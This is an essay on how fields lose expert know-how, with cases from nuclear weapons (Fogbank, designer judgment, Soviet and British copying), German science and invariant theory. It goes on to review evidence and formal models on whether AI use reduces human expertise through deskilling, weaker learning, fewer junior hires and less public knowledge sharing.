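The new Fogbank was purer than the original, and the warhead needed one of the impurities. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which draws on the Los Alamos weapons laboratory's journal, explains that engineers had rebuilt the process from historical records. A column from Microsoft (2016) about forgotten software links the problem to modern cleaning processes.

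If the impurity had come in with the ingredients, nobody in the 1980s would have had a reason to write it down, and the retired staff might not have known about it either. If production had never stopped, staff could have kept the impurity in by habit, much as visitors to a working TEA laser copied the position of its capacitor. An AI model trained on the Fogbank records would not have learned about the impurity from them, although it might have suggested impurities as something to test.

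The delay cost $69 million. Fixing production cost $22 million, and developing the substitute after all cost $23 million. The other $24 million kept the assembly plant in Texas on standby for a year, partly so that its technicians would not lose their skills. These sums are small compared with the cost of the whole W76 programme, which NNSA estimates from 2004 to 2006 put at between $2.1 billion and $6.2 billion.

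The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation disputed press reports that vanishing expertise had caused the delay, and blamed bad management instead. The audit supports much of this, since the delay in opening the plant almost exactly matches the delay in the warhead. But even the original plan allowed two years to relearn something the country had done in the 1980s. Better management might have kept the warhead on schedule, but relearning would still have taken time and money.

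GAO also describes a plastic part that the agency no longer made, used in another weapon, the B61 bomb. An attempt to develop a better material failed and added $11 million to the programme's cost. The agency eventually took the plastic from other B61s that the military was retiring. Old stock can make up for lost know-how until it runs out.

### What the designers could not write down

Fogbank's makers kept poor records, but the warheads' designers had good reason to record what they knew and had some of the fastest computers in the world. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, most of them American, for a study that MacKenzie included in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

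The designers worked with computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines, which combined established physics with corrections from test explosions. One interviewee thought the programs accounted for 95 per cent of what happened at best, and sometimes only 50 per cent. A prediction within 25 per cent of the measured energy of an explosion counted as "pretty good". Designers therefore had to judge which results to trust and which small changes mattered. When a factory found a nick or scratch on a part, a designer had to decide whether it was harmless. In the late 1980s Livermore, one of the two main US design laboratories, handled 150 to 200 requests for such decisions a month for each weapon system.

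One designer tried to put all this into a classified textbook but gave up because the knowledge was "too dynamic". New designers learned it by working beside senior ones. They took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another counted about seventy.

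Many of these witnesses opposed a ban on nuclear tests, so they had an interest in saying that only people with experience of testing could judge whether a weapon would work. But MacKenzie and Spinardi report that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgment, and nor did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to argue that programs were enough.

An earlier pause in testing suggests that judgment can fade without anyone noticing. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons for three years from 1958. Some senior staff left, and those who remained came to trust their computer programs more, although they had no new explosions to check them against. After testing resumed, one test showed that designers had badly underestimated the effects of ageing, which cast doubt on many of the weapons in service.

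### Copying from a diagram

The Soviet Union's experience copying the American plutonium bomb suggests that a written design does not contain everything that matters. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for the Soviet Union, gave it a detailed diagram and description of the bomb. Soviet scientists decided to make a copy because that seemed safer than using their own design. Yuli Khariton, who led them, later said that they still had to do all the same calculations and experiments.

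Britain had about twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory. In 1944 British planners expected an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons. The team had to change the design twice, so it never produced the copy it had intended.

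The table uses the dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi collected.

| Country | Detailed design from an earlier programme | Designers from an earlier programme | Years to first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No | 3 |
| Soviet Union | Yes | No | 4 |
| Britain | Yes, from memory | Yes | 5 |
| France | None known | No | 5 |
| China | None known | No | About 9 |

France apparently had neither documents nor experienced people and took as long as Britain, which had both, so these times do not show that either made a programme faster. But the times are also a poor measure of how long the design work took, because each country had to produce its own uranium or plutonium, and some were richer or in more of a hurry than others. The detailed histories of the Soviet and British programmes are better evidence. Both programmes set out to copy something and ended up repeating much of the original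 work.

Later teams did have the advantage of knowing that a bomb was possible. The Soviet team also knew which approaches had worked, so it could pursue fewer at once. Some useful skills were also available outside weapons laboratories, for example in the civil nuclear industry. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that after a break of perhaps two generations, the know-how might disappear and engineers would have to reinvent the weapons, though with a head start. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) also includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament harder to reverse.

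### Keeping better records

Fuller records would have helped with Fogbank, but people in a field also have to remember that their records exist. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made the plutonium cores of most US warheads from 1952 to 1989 and documented everything. After it closed, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the records went into boxes in a vault, and people nearly forgot about them.

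Los Alamos National Laboratory now also films its experts and puts the videos online for training. One of the staff running the project says that much of the information exists only in people's heads, and that time is running out because so many of them are retiring. In 2026, the laboratory devoted a whole issue of its national-security magazine to preserving and sharing knowledge.

Interviews can capture much of what manuals leave out, especially if the interviewer is a newcomer taking over the job. They are less likely to capture something like the Fogbank impurity, because the interviewer would not know to ask about it and the expert might not know the answer. To find such gaps, a laboratory could ask a new team to make the product from the records while the old team is still there to help.

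### Professors and buildings

The weapons cases involve a few organisations with unusual secrets. Economists have found larger samples in ordinary science, where researchers publish most of what they discover.

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from universities. Some science departments lost more than half their staff, while others lost nobody. Allied bombing during the war destroyed some university buildings but not others. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) treated these losses as two natural experiments. Neither the government nor the bombers chose targets for their research quality, so comparing the later output of departments that lost staff or buildings with that of departments that did not can show how much the people and the buildings mattered.

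Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is a typical gap between departments. Losing 10 per cent of its buildings reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations. Departments recovered from the bombing, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, nearly half a century later. Losing star scientists did far more damage than losing other scientists, which Waldinger attributes to the stars' role in attracting other good scientists. Buildings might matter more today, since many sciences now depend on expensive equipment.

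The dismissals also harmed the students who stayed. In an earlier paper, *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger followed doctoral students in mathematics. When the average quality of a department's professors fell by one standard deviation, its students became 13 percentage points less likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal and 10 points less likely to ever become full professors. The students could still read the dismissed professors' papers, but this did not make up for losing the professors themselves.

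In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger found no evidence that established professors who kept their jobs became less productive when good colleagues in their department were dismissed. The lasting damage therefore seems to have come mainly from failing to recruit and train equally good replacements.

These are losses to German universities. Science as a whole lost less, because many of the dismissed scholars kept working in Britain or the United States and trained students there. If a whole generation of experts retired without successors, no other country would gain them.

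### When a leading scientist dies

Losing an expert can also open a field to new people. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still doing research. It compared the small subfields in which they had worked with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

After a leading scientist died, their former collaborators published less in the subfield. Other researchers published about 8 per cent more, and the extra papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Many of their authors were new to the subfield and drew on different earlier work. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still active. Newcomers were less likely to enter where the remaining researchers formed a tight group or where the leader's collaborators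 controlled funding and journals.

A subfield can benefit from an eminent scientist's death even though the scientist's collaborators do not. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang found that when eminent life scientists died suddenly or early, their co-authors' quality-adjusted output suffered a lasting drop of 5 to 8 per cent.

The newcomers in these studies were already trained biologists and doctors with their own laboratories and grants. One leader had died, but the subfield still had other researchers, and thousands more in the life sciences could move into it. The pressure-vessel specialty might benefit in the same way if its dominant expert retired and younger engineers tried methods that this person had dismissed. It probably would not benefit if 250 of its 300 experts retired and nobody outside had the training to take over.

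### A theory that ran out of students

In mathematics, a subject can fade even though every important paper is still in the library. Invariant theory was a major branch of algebra in the second half of the nineteenth century. It studies quantities that stay the same when someone rewrites an expression in new variables. For the expression ax² + bxy + cy², one such quantity is b² − 4ac. In x² + 3xy + y², it equals 9 − 4 = 5. Replacing x with x + y gives x² + 5xy + 5y², and the quantity is still 25 − 20 = 5.

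Longer expressions have many invariants, and mathematicians spent years calculating them by hand. In 1868 Paul Gordan proved that for expressions in two variables, a finite list of invariants generates all the others. In 1890 David Hilbert extended this to any number of variables, with an abstract argument that did not show how to find the list.

In *The Death of a Mathematical Theory* (1966), the sociologist Charles Fisher argued that invariant theory declined largely because its leading figures trained few students who made careers in it. Mathematicians often say instead that Hilbert killed the subject by solving its main problem. But people went on publishing about invariants after 1890, and they still had plenty to do, including finding the lists that Hilbert had shown to exist. Emmy Noether, for example, worked out more than 300 invariants and related expressions for one type of formula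 in a dissertation under Gordan, finished in 1907. She then turned to abstract algebra and became one of its founders.

By the time Fisher's article appeared, mathematicians were already returning to the subject. David Mumford's *Geometric Invariant Theory* (1965) used Hilbert's ideas from the 1890s to solve problems in geometry. In 1984 Joseph Kung and Gian-Carlo Rota published a modern account of the old methods of calculation. Later mathematicians had found the notation of those methods hard to justify or even follow.

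Mathematics is unusually well suited to this kind of recovery because a reader can check a proof without materials or equipment. Reviving invariant theory still took people with suitable training. Mumford and Rota had learned neighbouring subjects from living teachers, and those subjects had grown partly out of invariant theory. Probably no one could have revived it from published work alone if algebra and geometry had lost their experts too.

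### Which losses last?

None of these fields lost a capability for good, but that partly reflects which losses get noticed. We know about Fogbank because the government needed it again, and about invariant theory because mathematicians noticed its absence. If everyone forgot a method and nobody needed it again, no one would report it missing. Permanent losses are therefore probably more common than these examples suggest, especially losses of small facts that no one has a reason to look for.

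Lost skills could be recovered where someone still wanted the result and could pay for years of failed attempts. A clear test of success also helped. The bomb-makers could tell whether a bomb had exploded, and the Fogbank engineers could tell that their batches were wrong. People in a field whose mistakes take decades to appear might believe they had recovered a skill when they had not, just as the weapons designers overestimated their programs during the pause in testing.

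Newcomers improved a field after it lost a dominant figure when many trained researchers were free to enter it. German science departments lost leading figures too, but they also lost many of the people who would have taught and attracted the next generation, and their output stayed lower for decades.

Pressure-vessel engineers could probably relearn how to read a noisy ultrasound trace if they had cracked steel to practise on, because they could cut it open to check their readings. The warning that a formula fails above 400 °C is more likely to stay lost, because engineers who had never heard of the limit would have no reason to test for it until a vessel failed.

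## Is AI reducing the number of human experts?

AI could leave a field with fewer experts even if it never replaces one. Practising experts may lose skill by relying on it, novices may learn less if it does their exercises for them, and fewer people may enter the field if employers give it the junior work. Researchers have found signs of all three. The evidence is strongest for novices, though it comes mostly from short experiments, and weakest for practising experts. Recruitment seems to be falling in some jobs, but economists disagree about how much of the decline AI has caused.

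### Do practising experts lose skill?

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a flexible camera to search the bowel for growths called adenomas, some of which turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

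Four Polish centres introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the introduction. Doctors found adenomas, which can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. The 19 doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average, so they had mastered the skill long before they had the software.

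The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have caused the fall in the detection rate. In January 2022 Poland suspended its national screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The detection rate still fell after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come, and the chance of having an adenoma varies with a patient's complaint.

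They also found that, with the software switched on, the doctors detected adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. This is hard to interpret, because such software raises the rate by about eight percentage points in randomised trials. A change in the patients could explain why both rates were low. So could a loss of skill that the software only partly made up for, which is closer to Budzyń and colleagues' interpretation. Advanced adenomas matter most for preventing cancer, and the number found per examination did not change.

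Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
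| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first after adjustment for differences between patients. The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but afterwards they showed no clear benefit and no loss of skill. The study could have missed a modest change, especially since three of these doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

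The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Norwegian study also ignored growths under 5 mm, so it could not have detected a decline limited to those.

A Japanese hospital offers a closer comparison with Poland, because it put the software in half its examination rooms and its doctors worked both with and without it. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 matched patients over three years and found no decline in detection rates in examinations without AI. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved. However, gains from ordinary practice over those three years could have hidden a small loss of skill.

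Many clinicians fear deskilling, but there is little direct evidence of it. In a survey of US health workers that Scientific American reported in June 2026, 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. But a review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. None of the three colonoscopy studies tested doctors who had worked only with AI for many years, the group in which a lasting loss of skill seems most likely.

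### Do novices learn less?

Novices who rely on AI may never acquire the skills that experienced doctors risk losing. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to do two tasks with Trio, a Python software library that none of them had used. More than half had coded for at least seven years, so they were novices only at this library. Half of the 52 programmers could use an AI assistant that could write the complete, correct code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

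The AI group scored about four points lower out of 27, which the paper reports as a 17 per cent difference. They did not finish significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own.

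How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal.

| What they did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it until they understood | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
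| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the ones who asked for explanations may have been better learners already. Still, the people who asked only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who handed everything to the assistant. The assistant was GPT-4o in a chat window, an old model by now. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with coding agents, which require less thought from the user.

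Telling novices to practise without AI may not be enough to stop them using it. In an early pilot by Shen and Tamkin, 35 per cent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot with stricter warnings, about a quarter still did.

Larger experiments have had similar results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI improved their results while they had it, but afterwards they did worse on their own and gave up more often. In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once help was no longer available. That comparison is weaker evidence, since people who were struggling may have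 asked for help more often.

The design of an AI tutor can remove much of the harm to learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave some Turkish high-school students one of two AI tutors for mathematics practice and gave a control group neither. One tutor worked like ordinary ChatGPT. It raised practice scores by 48 per cent, but its users then scored 17 per cent lower than the control group in an exam without AI. The other tutor gave hints prepared by teachers and withheld the answers. Its users did far better than the control group in practice and about as well in the exam.

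Go is the best example of AI making experts better. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues used a Go program to score 5.8 million moves that professionals had played since 1950. The quality of play rose markedly after 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players. Professionals also began to play more moves that nobody had tried before. They study with AI but compete without it, so a player who only copied the program's answers would soon start losing.

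Something similar may happen in competitive programming. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice and contest site that does not enforce limits on AI. Users whose practice followed a pattern that the study links to AI improved more slowly, except for those who were also on the rosters of two major contests that ban AI. Such contests may therefore select people who use AI to practise more rather than less. The study could not show that the contests gave anyone good habits.

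In Henrich's formula, AI raises the copying loss when its help replaces practice, and lowers it when it gives learners better examples, as a Go program does by showing every learner excellent moves. If learners throughout a profession fell as far behind as Shen and Tamkin's AI group did, the critical population would be about 2.6 times as large. But Shen and Tamkin quizzed people after an hour with a new programming library, so their result is weak evidence about a ten-year apprenticeship. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while data on how millions of people use AI do not show what they are learning. It concludes that current evidence does not prove AI is eroding learning at scale.

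### Are fewer people entering?

Even a sharp fall in recruitment would hardly have changed the number of experts yet. If it takes ten years to become an expert, someone not hired in 2023 would not have become one until 2033. Studies of hiring and enrolment can therefore give early warning of a decline, but they don't measure how many experts there are now.

Two US studies found a relative decline in young workers' employment in jobs where AI can do much of the work. Ide (2026) summarises both in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) found that junior employment fell by 9 per cent at firms that had adopted generative AI, relative to firms that had not, while senior employment was unaffected. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found a 16 per cent relative decline in early-career employment in the most exposed occupations, again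 with no corresponding fall among senior staff. The 16 per cent measures how far employment of these young workers fell behind that of young people in occupations that AI affects less, not the share who lost their jobs.

The gap may partly reflect a wider cut in technology hiring. US technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and began cutting back in 2022 as interest rates rose, just before ChatGPT appeared. Both studies controlled for several such influences and still found the gap. But the controls work better for a shock that hits all of a firm's jobs alike than for one that hits junior programmers hardest. Because programming is also among the jobs most exposed to AI, the effects of such a shock could be mistaken for the effects of AI.

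Results from other countries are mixed. Ide cites evidence of similar displacement in the United Kingdom, but Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that Danish workers had widely adopted chatbots with little measurable effect on earnings. In Brazil, AI seemed to displace young workers in administrative jobs but help those in production. In the US, Johnston and Makridis (2025) found gains in jobs and pay for younger workers, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the study's data were too coarse to show the losses. The evidence reasonably supports a decline in junior jobs in some US occupations, but not a general collapse in entry-level work.

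Enrolment in US computer science programmes has also fallen recently. AI is a plausible cause, but it is unclear from enrolment alone how much of the fall AI explains. Computing had been one of the fastest-growing subjects, so some of the fall may be a correction. Students may also be reacting to layoffs or headlines about AI more than to any change in the work itself. Graduate programmes depend heavily on foreign students, so tighter US visa rules may also have reduced graduate enrolment. The field may not lose future experts if the students turning away were only interested in the salary, but nobody knows yet whether that is the case.

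### Are people sharing less of what they know?

Experts can also stay in a field but stop sharing what they know in public writing. On Stack Overflow, a public website, programmers answer each other's questions. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs measured how the site changed after ChatGPT's release.

Activity on Stack Overflow was already changing, so the study compared it with activity on similar programming sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and on forums about mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25 per cent relative to these sites. The true effect may be larger, because some users of the comparison sites were probably using ChatGPT as well.

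Experienced and inexperienced users cut back on posting by similar amounts, and the average quality of posts, as rated by other users, did not change significantly. The site was therefore losing useful material as well as beginners' repetitive questions.

In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2024), Burtch, Lee and Chen found a decline at Stack Overflow but none in comparable groups on Reddit, a discussion site where people also go for company. Programmers who no longer post may know as much as ever, but they have stopped adding to the public data that later AI models and programmers would have learned from. The next section covers formal models of how people choose between asking AI and learning for themselves.

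### When the best experts take fewer apprentices

Counting junior jobs can miss a loss of expertise, because what juniors learn also depends on whom they work with. The economist Ide built a formal model of this. In the model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Novices can learn only by working beside an expert, and they end up with exactly that expert's level of skill. Every project needs one expert and a fixed set of routine tasks, some of which machines can do better than novices.

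Suppose a field has 12 experts and 12 novices, and each project needs one expert to run it and four novices. Only the best three experts run projects, and all 12 novices learn from them. If a machine then takes over half the novices' tasks, each project needs only two novices, so six experts can run projects. Every novice still has a job, but the average teacher is worse because half the novices now learn from the fourth, fifth and sixth best experts.

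Output rises at first because the machines do their share of the tasks better, and because the novices whom the top experts no longer need let other experts run their own projects. The harm comes later, when novices who had weaker teachers become weaker experts and teach the next generation.

The main result follows from a short calculation. Let s be the number of novices per project. Since there are as many novices as experts, only the top 1/s of experts can teach. Ide assumes that skill follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few people are far better than everyone else, at least among the most skilled. A number θ between 0 and 1 describes how common such people are. In this distribution, the least skilled member of the top 1/s is s^θ times as skilled as the least skilled expert overall. The next generation consists entirely of copies of that top group, so:

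growth in skill per generation = s^θ

In Ide's illustration, θ is 0.5 and machines are twice as productive as novices at the tasks they take over. Automation cuts the number of novices per project from 1.7 to 1.2, which slows skill growth from 30 per cent per generation to about 10 per cent. The table applies Ide's output formula to these values.

| Generations after automation | Output compared with no automation |
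|---|---|
| 0 | 68% higher |
| 1 | 41% higher |
| 2 | 19% higher |
| 3 | About the same |
| 4 | 16% lower |

Ide's discount factor implies that a generation lasts about ten years, so output would fall behind after roughly 30 years. These values are only illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for a real field.

The best experts automate anyway because the later harm falls on others. A novice would gladly pay to work beside one of them, but novices in the model have no savings, and they cannot borrow because a lender cannot seize know-how if they default. They can pay only by accepting lower wages, which cannot go below zero. Novices who work with the best experts already earn nothing, and a good enough machine is still worth more to the expert than a free novice. Junior bankers who work 100-hour weeks beside leading dealmakers come close to this in real life.

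In Ide's model, automation slows the growth of knowledge but never causes a decline, because novices copy their teachers perfectly. In Henrich's model, learners usually end up less skilled than their teachers, and under that assumption the same automation could cause a decline. If novices in Ide's illustration acquired only 85 per cent of their teacher's skill, skill would grow by about 11 per cent per generation without the new automation and shrink by about 7 per cent with it.

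There is some evidence that teachers matter as much as the model assumes. Ide cites research by Emanuel and colleagues (2026) at a large US firm, where young software engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. Oyer (2006) found that economists who graduated in years with few academic jobs started at lower-ranked institutions and later published less. It is unknown whether AI is moving juniors towards weaker teachers, because the hiring studies do not track where displaced juniors go. Ide has only press reports that some graduates are joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

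### When the harm fails to appear

Automation does no damage in Ide's model if it lets the best experts run more projects. Suppose an expert used to supervise one project with four novices. If machines save enough time for the expert to supervise two projects with three novices each, six people learn from that expert instead of four. This requires machines that are so much better than novices that they need far less checking. It also requires that the remaining tasks not be a bottleneck. If supervising the remaining novices is the bottleneck, faster machines free hardly any of the expert's time. Ide thinks the fall in junior hiring so far fits displacement of novices better than it fits this case.

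New kinds of junior work can also make up for those lost to automation. Ide gives the example of the spreadsheet, which took over clerks' arithmetic but created work for junior analysts, who had to clean data and audit complicated formulas. If technology adds enough valuable tasks that only people can do, the best experts take on more novices and skill grows faster.

The effect of AI on training depends largely on which tasks it takes over. Some routine work teaches novices nothing because they do it away from the expert, so automating it raises output without reducing learning. An apprentice inspector learns little from typing measurements into a report, but might learn a lot from arguing with a senior inspector about a doubtful trace. If there are fewer training places, each novice may also get more of the expert's attention, which would offset some of the harm.

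Using AI can be worthwhile even if it slows the growth of skill. In Ide's model, the gains come before the losses, so total welfare falls only if people give enough weight to future generations.

The largest omission in Ide's model is AI that teaches. The model's machines do tasks, but novices can learn only from people. Ide acknowledges that AI might spread tacit knowledge by giving novices many examples and guidance whenever they ask, as Go programs already do. The model would then overstate the harm. The harm would matter even less if AI could do the experts' own work, a possibility that needs separate treatment.

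### Protecting apprenticeship

Ide suggests subsidies for junior posts that come with good teachers, public support for training similar to a medical residency, and taxes or limits on some tools that automate entry-level work. The subsidy best addresses the problem in the model, because it replaces the payment that novices cannot make and leaves experts free to use automation. A tax on automation would be cruder, because it would also discourage tools that remove only tedious work. Either policy has to target the quality of the teaching, since paying firms just to hire more juniors could fill posts in which nobody teaches them.

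Firms have a reason to leave training to others. In Emanuel and colleagues' study, young engineers who had worked near experienced colleagues were more likely to be poached for better jobs. A firm that trains people well therefore pays for skills that its competitors may end up using. This is an old argument for funding training with public money or an industry-wide levy, and AI strengthens it by making juniors less useful until they are trained.

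The learning experiments suggest cheaper measures. Employers and schools can choose tools that give hints before answers, as Bastani and colleagues' second tutor did. Professions can also occasionally test people without AI, which gives novices a reason to learn and shows who has learned. Hospitals that use AI in colonoscopy could keep some sessions without it, to give doctors practice and check whether their unaided detection rates are falling.

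In the pressure-vessel specialty, a firm could let AI read most ultrasound traces but have apprentices read some of them before seeing the AI's answer. A senior inspector would then go through the disagreements with the apprentices, and occasionally they would cut open a scrapped vessel to see who had been right. This would take expensive hours and produce no extra inspections that year, so a firm under pressure to cut costs would probably drop this training first.

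## What happens when people ask AI instead of learning?

Asking AI is usually quicker than working out an answer yourself, so asking may be a sensible choice for each person. But the AI learned its answers from people who did work them out. Several researchers have built formal models of what happens as more people ask and fewer learn. Nobody has calibrated these models to a real profession, so their numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts.

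### Rogers' paradox

In the oldest of these models, described by the anthropologist Alan Rogers in 1988, a population's environment changes now and then, and the best way to behave changes with it. Some people work out the best behaviour for themselves, which takes effort. Others copy somebody at random, which takes no effort but works only if that person was right and the environment has not changed since.

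Suppose a right answer is worth 1, the effort of finding it out takes away 0.3, and each fact has a 5 per cent chance of changing per generation. People who find out for themselves are always right and end up with 0.7. The first copiers do much better, because almost everyone they could copy has just found out, so they are right 95 per cent of the time without that effort. Copying therefore spreads, and before long copiers are copying other copiers, whose information may be generations old. An answer found seven generations ago has only a 70 per cent chance of still being right. Copying stops spreading when copiers do no better than people who find out for themselves, and by then everyone is back at 0.7. This result, in which copying spreads but leaves nobody better off, is called Rogers' paradox.

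Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, added an AI system to a simulation of 1,000 people. The system learned from the whole population in every round, and anyone could copy it without penalty. Average success settled at the same level as when everyone had to learn alone. Raising the penalty for copying other people, which made the AI system more attractive, did not change this.

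### Why the AI model ends up 70 per cent right

The AI system in that simulation only tracked the population's average, and Le's formal model adds the training loop. A learner finds out a fact at cost c and is always right, while an asker relies on the current AI model at practically no cost. Everyone then writes down their answer, and the next AI model trains on that text. Only learners contribute new data, because askers repeat what the AI model told them.

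A learner ends up with 1 − c, and an asker with a, the AI model's accuracy. If a is higher than 1 − c, some learners switch to asking, the training text becomes less fresh, and accuracy falls. If a is lower, some askers go back to learning and accuracy rises. The switching stops only when the two are equal:

a = 1 − c

With c at 0.3, the AI model therefore ends up right 70 per cent of the time, however large or well designed it is.

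The next step is to find how much fresh text this takes. Let f be the fresh share of the training text and u the chance that a fact changes between one AI model and the next. If AI models copy perfectly, the next one's accuracy is

(1 − u) × [f + (1 − f) × a]

Setting this equal to a, with a at 0.7 and u at 0.05, gives an f of about 0.12, so about 12 per cent of the text has to come from people who found out the facts for themselves. The table gives results for other values of a, again with 5 per cent of facts changing.

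| Cost of finding out | AI model's accuracy | Fresh share needed, perfect copying | Fresh share needed, copying loses 10% of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 47% | 72% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 12% | 29% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 4% | 10% |

The AI model is least reliable on the questions that are most expensive to answer. In the pressure-vessel specialty, it would do well on questions that an engineer can look up in a standard, but badly on how a steel behaves above 400 °C, which somebody has to test in a furnace.

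Some fresh text is necessary even if facts never change, because copying loses some of them. With a cost of 0.3 and a 10 per cent loss, the share of fresh text is 19 per cent. The share needed also depends on how the AI model handles conflicting text. If the model always gives the majority answer, it repeats an outdated fact until corrections outnumber the old statements. In Le's simulation, this raised the share needed from 12 to 32 per cent.

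Developers could respond by choosing their training text more carefully, but the improvement would not last. If they could recognise what learners write and gave it five times the weight of other text, accuracy would jump. More people would then stop learning, and accuracy would drift back to 70 per cent. By the same equations, fewer than 3 per cent of people would still be learning at that point, far fewer than before.

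### When some people learn more cheaply than others

The finding that nobody gains depends on everyone facing the same cost of learning. But an experienced inspector can settle in an hour a question that would take a beginner a month. Le therefore spread the costs evenly between 0 and 0.6, with AI models writing 30 per cent of the training text directly. Accuracy settled at 81 per cent. People whose cost was below 0.19, about a third of the population, kept learning, and the rest asked AI. The average result was 0.84, compared with 0.70 without AI. The people who had found learning hardest gained the most.

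This picture is more encouraging and probably more realistic. The AI model's accuracy now depends on the people who are only just willing to find out for themselves. Le treats the effort each person needs to find out as fixed, but training and practice reduce it. If lack of practice raised that effort by half for everyone, the same equations would give an accuracy of about 77 per cent. More AI-written text also lowers accuracy, from 84 per cent when there is none to 76 per cent when it makes up 60 per cent of the total.

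### Why cheap checking helps

People can also ask the AI model and then test its answer. Le's checkers spend a little effort comparing the answer with the world, and find out for themselves only if it is wrong. Researchers in cultural evolution proposed a similar solution to Rogers' paradox in 2007.

Suppose again that all costs are equal, with finding out costing 0.3 and a check costing 0.05. Catching a wrong answer gains the checker 0.7, which is the value of a right answer (1) minus the cost of finding it. Checking is worthwhile if the AI model is wrong more than 0.05/0.7, or about 7 per cent, of the time. When accuracy rises above 93 per cent, some people stop checking and it falls, and when it drops below that, more people check and it recovers. The average result settles at about 0.93, as it did in Le's simulation, well above the 0.70 people would get without AI.

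Checking works here because it improves the checkers' own answers, and the correct text they write improves the next AI model. But even if AI models write no training text directly, about 68 per cent of people have to check to keep accuracy at 93 per cent. The cost of checking also has to be low. At a cost of 0.15 per check, accuracy reaches only 79 per cent, and at 0.21 or more the advantage disappears.

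For an engineer asking whether a crack will grow, the only real way to check an AI model's answer may be a laboratory test that takes as much work as finding the answer from scratch. People who check answers must also be able to find the right one when the model is wrong, so a field cannot rely on checking alone after its members have forgotten how to learn. Le has not tested any of these results with real users.

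### Private advice and public knowledge

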